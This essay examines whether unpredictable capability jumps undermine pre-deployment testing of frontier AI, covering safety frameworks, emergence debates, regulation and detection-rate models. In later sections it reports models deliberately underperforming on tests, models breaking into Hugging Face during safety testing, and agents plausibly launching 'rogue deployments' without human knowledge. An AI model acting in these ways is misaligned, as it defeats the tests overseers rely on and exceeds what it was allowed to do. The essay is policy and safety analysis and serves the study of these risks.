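# Do Unpredictable Capability Jumps Undermine Testing AI Models Before Deployment?

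## What is an evaluate-then-deploy strategy, and what must be true for it to work?

In an evaluate-then-deploy strategy, a developer tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities and uses the results to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. The strategy applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. METR, a research organisation that evaluates such models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Twenty companies have promised to publish such a policy under commitments that date from a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

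Parts of the strategy are now law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

### How developers train and scale a model

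A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the network further on chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. Even after that, a model can produce better results with the same weights if it has more time to compute before it answers.

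Developers scale up a model by training it with more weights, more data and more computing, or "compute", which researchers count in arithmetic operations. They spend so much on scale because part of the return is predictable. Regularities known as scaling laws let researchers estimate in advance how much each tenfold increase in training compute will lower the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a developer can predict the next model's loss without knowing whether that model could help a beginner troubleshoot a failed virology experiment.

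Raw compute is also a poor way to compare models from different years, because training methods improve. Effective compute corrects for this by adjusting training computation for better algorithms. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 15 a year. However, the underlying studies are consistent with efficiency gains anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year, so effective compute could be growing anywhere from tenfold to thirtyfold. The measure also captures little of the gains from post-training or from longer computing at run time, which account for a growing share of recent progress.

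### The steps of the strategy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework's biological category shows how the steps fit together.

The work begins with a threat. Developers and outside specialists describe who might cause a catastrophe, by what route, and where a model could help. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages, from the idea through acquisition, magnification and formulation to release. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar chain of six stages and write the attacker's chance of success as a product:

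$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Here each $p_i$ is the chance of completing stage $i$ after completing all the earlier ones. The formula explains why threat descriptions pay so much attention to obstacles. If a model doubles the chance of success at one stage, it doubles the whole product, yet the product stays tiny so long as some laboratory stage remains nearly impossible for a beginner. (Where an attacker can choose among several routes through a stage, Anterola and colleagues warn, a single small number for that stage understates the risk.)

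Next the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. Limits on training compute are easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Limits on estimated risk would be the most direct, but nobody can yet calculate that risk reliably. Most companies have chosen capability thresholds as a compromise; METR found them in nine of the twelve policies.

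OpenAI has two thresholds in biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with only basic relevant training, in creating known biological or chemical threats. This assistance is judged against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

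The next step is to test the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence of increasingly demanding tests. A developer can first compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it may not need further testing. If it scores higher, the developer can test for particular bottlenecks. For example, if experts believe that novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, the developer can test whether the model can guide them through laboratory protocols. The most demanding method simulates a large part of the threat. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the difference in success. Anterola and colleagues find that most existing biological tests measure planning and parts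 of the enhancement of an agent, and that there are no agreed AI tests for the later stages of formulation and delivery.

A test score is worth little unless the testers tried hard to get a good one. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) or more computing at run time. Testers may also put the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and lets it work in a loop. The effect can be large. Bengio and colleagues cite a model, s1, that scored substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it could compute for longer. Testers also have to separate inability from unwillingness, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens may still know the answer. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared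 include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

Someone then has to compare the result with the threshold, which takes judgment because the threshold is written in words and no benchmark score is equivalent to "meaningful counterfactual assistance". When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached High in biology, but treated it as High as a precaution. Anthropic has written of its own lower biological threshold that it is hard to be confident whether a given model passes it. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, no longer names in advance the tests that would decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead requires a compelling argument that the risk has not risen significantly. Outside reviewers have criticized this vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)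 judged that vague commitments make company decisions difficult to predict, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Developers often act once they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof that the model has it. Some also add a safety margin by setting the test result that triggers action below the level they think is dangerous.

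The last step is deciding whether to deploy the model. If a model stays below High, OpenAI may release it under its ordinary rules. If it reaches High, OpenAI commits to having security controls in place during development and to not deploying the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Typical measures include filtering inputs and outputs, checking who the users are, releasing to a small group first, and protecting the weights against theft. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

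If a developer's policy sets no threshold for a capability, a test result for that capability has no fixed consequence. Anthropic's policy has had no cybersecurity threshold since February 2026. Anterola and colleagues point out that the strong hacking results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model that April therefore activated no protocol under the policy. By contrast, they note, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and released it with new safeguards, even though it did less well on the same simulated network.

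### Emergence and capability jumps

Testing before deployment would be easier if dangerous abilities grew as steadily as the loss falls. An ability is called emergent if it appears in larger models but was not predicted from the results of smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the term common in the field and collected dozens of examples. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose only at $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion weights, so the point at which the rise occurs is not a fixed property of the task.

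In another of their examples, experts misread a lack of improvement as models grew. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the network's design or training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the suggested design changes, and it beat chance.

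A capability jump is a gain between one test and the next that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. Possible causes include emergence, a new training method, and a better way of using an existing model. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models abruptly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Emergence and better prompting can also combine. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ operations or more, so a tester who tried it on a smaller model would have concluded that it was useless.

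Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether emergence is real or a product of the scoring. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that it comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. If three models have a 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, their chances of getting the whole answer right are 3, 17 and 59 per cent, so steady progress looks like a leap. Of the 29 metrics they examined, 25 showed no emergence, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), and they could produce apparent emergence in image models by scoring them just as harshly. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models whose accuracy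 was still near chance. But they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there are no partly correct answers to overlook, and that the smooth loss did not let them predict when accuracy would rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then reported that two continuous metrics, applied to multiple-choice exams, still showed a turning point once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, still describes the suddenness as contested.

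The metric argument is less reassuring for safety testing than it first seems. The all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one, because an attacker who completes four stages out of five has no weapon. The attacker's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, just as the chance of getting the five-digit sum right is the product of the chances of getting each digit right. A smoother measure gives warning only if testers choose it beforehand and know how it translates into success at the whole task.

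### Three assumptions

Evaluate-then-deploy can keep a dangerous model from being released without adequate safeguards only if three things are true.

The test must show what the model can do. A high score is fairly good evidence of ability, but a low score may reflect a weak prompt, a missing tool or a test that covers the wrong part of the threat. Bengio and colleagues conclude that because results depend on the prompts and examples used, it is difficult to establish with high confidence that a system cannot perform a given dangerous task. Yet a decision to release the system without extra safeguards depends on showing that it cannot.

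The result must also stay valid until the next test. A developer tests one version of a model with one set of tools. Afterwards, its staff may train the model further, users may find better prompts and scaffolds, and the company may start using a stronger successor internally. Nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test. Between tests, the developer assumes that capabilities have not changed much, which is false by definition if there has been a capability jump.

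Finally, safeguards must be ready in time. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that defences against biological and cyber risks may take significant resources and lead time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that securing the hardware supply chains and facilities that protect model weights would probably take years, which is longer than any release schedule allows. OpenAI had some notice in biology, and in June 2025 it set out what it was preparing as its models approached the High level. It had much less notice in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that a few days of test results in August 2026 led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, and to pause internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

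## Why did unexpected capabilities become an argument for regulating frontier AI?

A company that follows evaluate-then-deploy by choice sets its own thresholds and can change them. The case for legally requiring tests before release developed in three papers published between February 2022 and July 2023, each written partly or wholly by AI company staff. All three start from the observation that developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do.

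### From surprise to regulation

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, all at Anthropic, described a paradox in which a company can forecast a new model's loss but not its specific abilities. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

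Their clearest example was GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which was below 1 per cent in versions with fewer than 6 billion weights, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. They also cited DeepMind's Gopher, which scored under 30 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam in versions below 6 billion weights and 60 per cent at 280 billion. The Gopher scores are weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the two sizes differ about fortyfold and a gradual improvement between them would have produced the same results.

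An ability can also surprise people because nobody has tested for it. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend, though they think nobody should use a language model for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk score designed for this purpose. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. This bias grew smoothly with model size from about 12 billion weights upwards, so plotting the trend would have revealed it.

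"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" warned that predictable returns make large training runs easier to justify, so companies keep building models whose abilities they will discover only afterwards. The paper first recommended a modest step, shared computing infrastructure, so that academics could study such models too.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that if developers can create dangerous abilities without meaning to, developers and regulators need tests that find them. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test smaller models before a big training run, the new model at intervals during the run, and the finished model both before and after release. In a mature system, developers might need approval from an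 auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run. They asked policymakers to require outside audits and to write tests for extreme risks into the rules on deployment.

They also admitted that unexpected capabilities limit what testing can show. Because some capabilities emerge only in larger models, small models are a poor guide to large ones, and people who trust the tests too much may release a dangerous model.

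*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named the observation the "unexpected capabilities problem" and combined it with two other problems. The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. The proliferation problem is that abilities spread fast. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running a finished one cost far less. As a result, many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

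Each problem makes the others worse. A developer cannot design safeguards against an ability it does not know about, and it may not learn that a model needed protection until someone has copied it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that rules for particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would leave a gap, because criminals and hostile governments do not work in a regulated sector.

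They proposed official safety standards, requirements to register and report, and enforcement that could include licensing. To address capability jumps, one suggested standard would limit the compute for a new model to some multiple of that used for the largest model already known to be safe, adjusted for better algorithms.

### The argument and its target

Put together, the papers support an argument with three premises:

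1. Developers cannot reliably foresee or detect every ability of a new model.
2. Some of these abilities could cause severe harm to the public.
3. After release, such harm is hard to prevent and the release is hard to undo.

The conclusion is that developers should have legal duties before release.

A law that applies before anyone knows what a model can do must identify risky models by something other than their capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation, but one option they gave was to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than, say, $10^{26}$ operations. Developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts. The threshold also exempts small firms and universities, because a training run of that size would have cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone.

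They recognized that a fixed compute threshold has a drawback, because the same compute produces more capable models every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations in mid-2023 would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ three years later. The threshold would therefore miss increasingly capable models, so they suggested using a formula to lower it. They also considered covering only models likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. But a new algorithm or a better dataset could make a model riskier in ways that this comparison would miss.

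### What governments adopted

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them with fines.

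In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, with a lower one of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety test results, but did not need permission to release a model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which remains in force, also covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, cites the 2023 paper, the EU Act and Biden's order together when discussing duties such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but the matching numbers do not prove that lawmakers took theirs from the paper.

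The Trump administration returned to pre-release review in June 2026. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the new order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

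Officials nevertheless found ways to hold models back. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the government acted against Anthropic's models because of their cyber capabilities, and that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the government's request, to allow time for assessment. Only the GPT-5.6 case closely fits the 2023 argument, because officials restricted access to find out what the model could do, whereas they acted against Anthropic's models over abilities that already worried them.

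Nobody outside the process can say how the government chooses which models to review. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, while open-source developers were largely left out. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that this kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few licensed companies, and that the industry could capture its regulators.

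### What smooth progress would change

Some critics think the argument's first premise is false. The claim that emergence is a product of the scoring came out weeks after more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a six-month pause in an open letter, citing "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Rylan Schaeffer, who led the work, told Stanford HAI that people need not fear stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

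Anderljung and colleagues replied that choosing a smooth measure is itself a guess. A wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because the number is close or because only one step went wrong, and these two measures can produce different forecasts.

Even if Schaeffer is correct and every ability improves smoothly on a suitable measure, that would weaken the first premise only for abilities that somebody is measuring. It would do little about abilities that nobody has thought to measure, as in the experiment with defendants, and it would not help with abilities that users add after release through fine-tuning, tools or better prompts.

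The premise that some abilities are dangerous does not depend on how suddenly they arrive, because gradual progress can also reach a dangerous level. Schaeffer himself accepted that artificial general intelligence could have huge consequences. In 2023 the premise was a forecast, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared dangerous enough to meet their definition. Since then, developers have treated several models as potentially dangerous because their tests could not rule out the danger.

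The third premise, about harm after release, is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but doing so does not undo earlier harm, and thieves may steal the weights before any release. The premise therefore supports strict duties before an open release, somewhat lighter ones for a model the company can withdraw, and security requirements that begin during development.

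A simple comparison of costs shows what better forecasts would do for a regulator. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm that a legal duty would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the duty. The duty is worth imposing when

$$pH > C$$

If nobody can tell in advance which models are dangerous, the probability $p$ that a model is dangerous is the same middling number for a whole class of models, and the regulator has to burden all of them or none. With good forecasts, $p$ is close to one for a few models, which the regulator can treat more strictly, and close to zero for the rest, which it can exempt. Predictability therefore makes regulation narrower, and it strengthens the case for regulating a model that everyone expects to be dangerous.

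As Shevlane and colleagues point out, safety rules for food, drugs, cars and airliners already rely on product testing, and regulators there do not need to show that the hazards are unpredictable. Bengio and colleagues give another argument for regulation that would hold even if every AI ability were perfectly predictable. Much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose business to a less careful rival.

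Unexpected capabilities can also weaken the case for mandatory testing, because tests may miss them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of lying, where a hundred honest answers in tests do not prove that a model cannot lie. The think tank concludes that policymakers should not rely on capability tests alone, and suggests adding legal liability, controls on hardware and internationally supervised research facilities. An ability that the developer could not have predicted is a good reason to require testing if a test of the finished model will reveal it, but a legal duty to run the test offers little protection if the test will miss the ability too.

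### Resilience and the evidence dilemma

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the emphasis on controlling models. They expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies, though they present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They think the main approach to catastrophic risks should be resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

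Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, explains that they distrust attempts to stop dangerous abilities from spreading because these depend on a single chokepoint, so one failure can defeat them. Resilience, by contrast, spreads the defences across society.

Unpredictable abilities partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. A hospital with well-secured computers is safer from every model, including one whose dangerous abilities were missed in testing. But securing a hospital takes time, and models might suddenly get better at hacking before the work is done. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, because it requires better everyday policymaking and because restrictions on AI companies are easier to justify than changes to society. They warn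 that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. Their objection is therefore strongest where defenders can prepare in advance, and weaker for harms such as an engineered pandemic, where one failure could be catastrophic.

The dispute is partly about when to act. Governments may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

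Capability jumps make the dilemma harder by shortening the time between the first clear evidence and the possible harm. Smooth progress would only partly ease the dilemma, because even when everyone knows what a model can do, it takes time to learn how people will use it and what damage results. Developers also hold much of the relevant information privately.

The two camps are fairly close on this last point. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to report what they are building and what their tests find. A reporting duty is less burdensome than a licensing requirement, is easier to repeal if the fears prove wrong, and gives governments evidence for their next decision. The camps still disagree about whether a government should block a model's release while waiting for that evidence.

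## How exactly could a capability jump defeat a test?

An accurate test result can still come too late, depending on how fast ability grows, how often the developer tests and how long safeguards take to prepare.

### Growth, test intervals and preparation time

Let $A$ be the ability of a developer's best AI model on some scale, and let $D$ be the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. The developer starts preparing safeguards when a test result reaches a chosen lower level, $W$, so the safety margin is $D - W$. Ability grows by $g$ points a month, the developer tests every $T$ months, and safeguards take $L$ months to prepare.

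In the worst case, ability passes $W$ just after a test. Nobody finds out until the next test, and by then ability has grown by another $gT$ points. Ability can therefore cross the danger level unseen, with no earlier warning, whenever

$$gT > D - W$$

A warning also has to leave time to act. To be sure that safeguards are ready, the developer needs

$$D - W \geq g(T + L)$$

Suppose danger begins at 100 points, and the developer starts preparing safeguards when a test shows an ability of at least 94. Ability grows by one point a month, tests run every three months, and the safeguards take three months to prepare. The latest possible warning then comes at 97 points, and the safeguards are ready just as ability reaches 100. If growth speeds up to three points a month, ability goes from 94 to 100 in two months, and there is a one-in-three chance that no test falls within that period.

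A capability jump of $J$ points beyond the trend uses up the margin in the same way, so the requirement becomes $D - W \geq g(T + L) + J$. In the original example, the successor to a model that scores 93 should score about 96 three months later. If it scores 102 instead, the developer has a dangerous model and no safeguards, even though both tests were accurate and the developer followed its policy. The two scores would be the same whether ability jumped in a day or climbed steeply for three months, so smooth progress is reassuring only if it is also slow compared with the testing schedule.

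This calculation assumes that a test reads ability correctly. (A test that reads five points too low has the same effect as a margin that is five points narrower.) Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, drop that assumption and give each level of danger a test sensitivity, $k$. If $k$ is constant, the chance that the tests have still not revealed the crossing when ability stands at $A$ is

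$$P_{\text{miss}} = e^{-k(A - D)}$$

They illustrate this with invented numbers, using a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. With a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing altogether is about 8 per cent. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built harder tests, the chance rises to about 40 per cent. At a sensitivity of 0.5, a model one point past the threshold has a 39 per cent chance of detection, and a model four points past it has an 86 per cent chance. A large jump is therefore easier to notice afterwards than a small one, provided that testers have already built tests well above the danger level. With the weaker tests above level 6, the chance of detecting the model four points past the threshold falls to 55 per cent.

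### Precursors that come early, late or never

In practice, $W$ and $D$ are often different abilities rather than two points on one scale. Developers look for a precursor capability, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, the ability to exploit a known flaw in a single program might be a precursor to the ability to take over a company's network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three ways this can turn out.

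In the intended case, a test finds the precursor while the dangerous ability is still far enough away for the developer to prepare. This happens when the margin covers growth during both the test interval and the preparation time.

Alternatively, the precursor does come first, but the dangerous ability follows sooner than expected, before the next scheduled test. The developer could have caught the precursor by testing more often, but might still have lacked time to build safeguards.

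The dangerous ability may also appear without its precursor, or at the same time as it. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that this could happen if some third factor produces both. For example, a training method that teaches models to recover from mistakes might make them better at both the small exploit and the full network attack in the same release. Testing for the precursor more often would not help here, because the precursor would not appear before the dangerous ability.

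Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call the assumptions behind precursor testing poorly supported. They show that such tests can fail to give warning, but they raise a missing precursor only as a possibility and give no example of a dangerous ability that arrived without one. A missing precursor is more plausible for some pairs of abilities than for others. A model can hardly carry out a complete attack without being able to perform its steps, so a test of those steps is logically connected to the danger. Scores on a general programming benchmark are only correlated with the danger, and a new training method could break that correlation.

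### Misuse, misalignment and harm before release

The consequences of a missed warning depend on who would cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish misuse by people from harm by a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers did not intend.

Outsiders need access to a model to misuse it. If an ability jumps past the danger level during training, a thorough test of the finished model can still find it, and the developer can delay the release until safeguards are ready. The delay costs the company sales but does not expose the public. For this to work, testers must be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart consider that feasible in principle, since testers can use a version without safety training or fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. But they think current tests fall short. The testers' advantage also disappears if someone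 steals or publishes the weights.

A misaligned model could do harm as soon as it has the ability and an opportunity, which may be during training or while the company's own staff are using it. Even a thorough test after training may come too late. Such a model might also deliberately do badly on the test, or use abilities that the testers failed to draw out. A capability jump removes the warning for both misuse and misalignment, but with misuse the developer still has a chance to act before release.

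METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) extends the argument to staff, who could misuse a model internally, and to criminals or foreign governments, who could steal its weights even if nobody is running it. METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone deploys them, rather than to cars and drugs, which are tested before sale because they mainly endanger their users. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent many harms by outside users.

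AI models have already caused harm before release. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The break-in is not in itself evidence of a capability jump, but it means that developers have to contain a model during testing, before they know from the results how much containment it needs.

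Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures, but METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their private information, so the exercise was not designed to hold them firmly to account.

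Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, also affects the rate of growth. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies can use their most capable systems to speed up AI research. If that works, $g$ rises, and a testing schedule that was adequate last year may be too slow this year. Regulation covers internal use only partly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California's SB 53 has since required quarterly summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about that use developers should disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that exempt research is not clearly separated from regulated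 deployment, so some systems in everyday internal use could escape the rules entirely.

### Abilities that nobody tests

All of this applies only if a test exists. For an ability nobody has thought of, the test interval is in effect infinite. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that people have missed.

Few testers look for such abilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) counted 33 safety benchmarks that dealt with risks people anticipate but do not yet understand, and two that dealt with entirely unforeseen behaviour. One way to search is open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 0 per cent for this, because the framework describes no procedure for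 finding new kinds of risk before deployment. It requires red teaming only after a model has passed one of its capability thresholds, so a model whose only dangerous abilities are unfamiliar would never trigger the search.

### A task with 32 steps

Steady progress can also look like a jump when only complete success counts, as with the five-digit sum in the dispute over emergence. The same arithmetic applies to an attack with 32 steps. If the model succeeds at each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the attack is

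$$P = p^{32}$$

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chain length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 3% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | about 14 steps |
| 98% | 52% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | 72% | about 69 steps |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is

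$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

When $p$ is already high, halving the failure rate roughly doubles this length. Gains that look small on a test of single steps can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks.

Suppose that three successive models succeed at 90, 95 and 98 per cent of steps, and that the developer's threshold is a 50 per cent chance of completing the attack. An earlier rise from 80 to 90 per cent barely changed the final score, but the rise from 95 to 98 per cent takes the model over the threshold. Each extra percentage point of step reliability adds about 1.2 points to the chance of full success when reliability is near 90 per cent, and about 17 points when it is near 98 per cent. A developer that decides how often to test based on how fast early end-to-end scores grew will therefore test too rarely later on.

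A tester who had only the full scores of 3 and 19 per cent, and continued them in a straight line, would forecast 35 per cent for the third model. If the tester also knew that the failure rate per step had halved from 10 to 5 per cent, and expected it to halve again, the forecast would be 44 per cent. This second forecast is still below the true 52 per cent, but it is much closer, and near enough to the threshold to justify starting on safeguards.

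Testers should score each step of a task as well as the final result. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn that pass/fail scoring gives zero to a model that gets 90 per cent of a process right and fails at the end. They recommend adding checkpoints and including some tests that are easier than the danger threshold. Testers should also start the model from each checkpoint, because if it fails at step 4 of a 32-step task, they otherwise can't tell whether it could have done the remaining steps.

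An average success rate across the steps can hide one hard step that holds back the whole attack. If a model succeeds at each of 31 steps 99.9 per cent of the time and at the remaining step 5 per cent of the time, its average is about 97 per cent. Putting that average into the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of full success, but the true chance is 5 per cent. If a new tool then raises the success rate on the hard step to 95 per cent, the chance of full success rises to 92 per cent. A tester who recorded each step separately would know which improvement to watch for.

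The right threshold for the whole task also depends on how many times an attacker can try. A 3 per cent chance of success per attempt gives about a 46 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, if defenders do not respond to the failures.

### Where independence fails

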